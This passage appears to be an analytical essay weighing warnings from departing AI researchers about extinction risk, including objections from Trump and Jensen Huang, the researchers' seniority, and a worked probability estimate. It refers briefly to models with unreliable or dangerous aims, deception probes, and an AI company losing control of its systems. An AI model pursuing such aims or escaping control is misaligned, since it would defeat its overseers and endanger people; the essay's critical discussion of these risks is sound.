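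The first of Trump's two arguments was that business leaders do not normally ask for regulation that could ruin them, so their request was suspicious. It is reasonable to question the companies' motives, especially as Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But those motives don't show that the danger is invented, and they are a poor explanation of what Chughtai and Engels did. Both had already left Google, and Engels had turned down two leading AI companies to join a nonprofit. Their new employers, METR and BlueDot Impact, do have an interest in the subject because they exist to address worries about AI risk. That is a reason to check the researchers' arguments, but a much weaker one than a financial stake in a company worth perhaps a trillion dollars.

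Trump's second argument was that restricting AI would help China. This is an objection to the United States slowing down on its own, and it could be correct even if AI is extremely dangerous. Altman answered that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that the industry needed the government's help with international coordination. Chughtai had also asked for coordination. Neither his research nor Engels's helps answer the political question of whether China would agree to it.

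Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the predictions of doom irresponsible and "not grounded on science", AFP reports. Huang has an obvious interest in continued growth, and stocks had fallen that morning on the prospect of slower data-centre construction, according to ABC News.

His criticism is nevertheless partly right, because no experiment has directly measured the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and none could. But the warnings also included the narrower claim that developers cannot yet make a model's aims reliable, and many experiments bear on that. To show that the warnings are unscientific, a critic would also have to explain why those experiments are wrong or irrelevant.

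### Seniority and secrecy

Neither man was senior. Chughtai was a research engineer, and neither appears to have led a team at DeepMind. Each had probably been there for only about a year. They may have known little about the company's plans for its strongest models or its discussions with governments. More senior staff might have known of safeguards that the two men were unaware of.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that senior people were generally calmer. Nolan reports that Marks wrote "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This was one person's impression, but Hubinger and Amodei had expressed similar fears publicly. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, had asked whether things were "moving too fast" and said he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

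Seniority also matters more for some claims than for others. An executive is better placed to know when a company will train its next model, but the people who built and tested a deception probe may know more than their managers about whether it works. Chughtai and Engels had done this kind of work themselves, and their main complaint was about the state of the methods.

A more serious weakness is that neither man disclosed internal evidence. Chughtai wrote that he had seen AI's development at Google firsthand, but the incident he cited had happened at OpenAI and was already public. Engels also relied on published reports. Readers cannot tell whether either man had seen something worse inside Google, or whether their alarm came mainly from public information.

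Benton argued that this secrecy was part of the danger, because an AI company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this, since outsiders could not use or examine the model mainly responsible. Employees of AI companies can see such models before anyone else, which is the best general argument for listening to them. But secrecy only explains why evidence might be missing, and it would make it equally hard for outsiders to learn that the risks were smaller than the insiders feared.

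Engels claims that models seem to be getting less aligned, but Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have said roughly the opposite. They say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. Both descriptions could be accurate if failures have become rarer but more serious. To settle the matter, someone would have to run the same tests on successive models, including unreleased ones, and publish the results.

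Outside investigators could do this, and Engels may be able to help in his new job. IT Home reports that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models, equivalent to its own staff's. The inquiry at OpenAI showed that outsiders can learn a great deal in a few days, but that the company under investigation may still decide which dates they examine and what they publish.

### From technical skill to a forecast of extinction

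Even with full access to every laboratory, an alignment researcher would not necessarily be good at predicting human extinction. Such a forecast combines several questions. It depends on whether anyone builds a system far more capable than people, whether that system has dangerous aims, and whether it could kill everyone despite attempts to stop it. Suppose someone gives these a 60, 50 and 35 percent chance respectively, each assuming that the previous one has happened:

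0.60 × 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.105

The result is about 10 percent. Chughtai and Engels's research is most relevant to the second number. Someone who accepted their judgement on that number but halved the other two would get 2.6 percent. Specialists in biosecurity, military systems or emergency response might be best qualified to estimate the third number, but even they have no comparable event to study.

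People who have not resigned also give high estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade is therefore not far from what other researchers have estimated. The survey shows that many technical specialists shared the concern, but being good at building AI doesn't make them, or those who resigned, good at forecasting its effects on the world.

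Such beliefs may not come from inside knowledge either. Benton defended Hubinger's sincerity by pointing out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. This is a good answer to suspicions of a commercial motive, but it also means that Hubinger took the danger seriously before today's models existed, so his concern cannot rest only on what he later saw at Anthropic. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to join a safety team, so the level of concern on such teams is an unreliable guide to the risk.

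Chughtai and Engels avoided part of this problem, because neither gave a numerical probability in the post announcing his warning. Their request for slower development doesn't depend on a precise figure either. Someone could support it while putting the risk of extinction at only 1 percent, if a slowdown would reduce that risk with acceptable downsides, or oppose it even at 10 percent, if they thought a slowdown would mainly help less careful developers.
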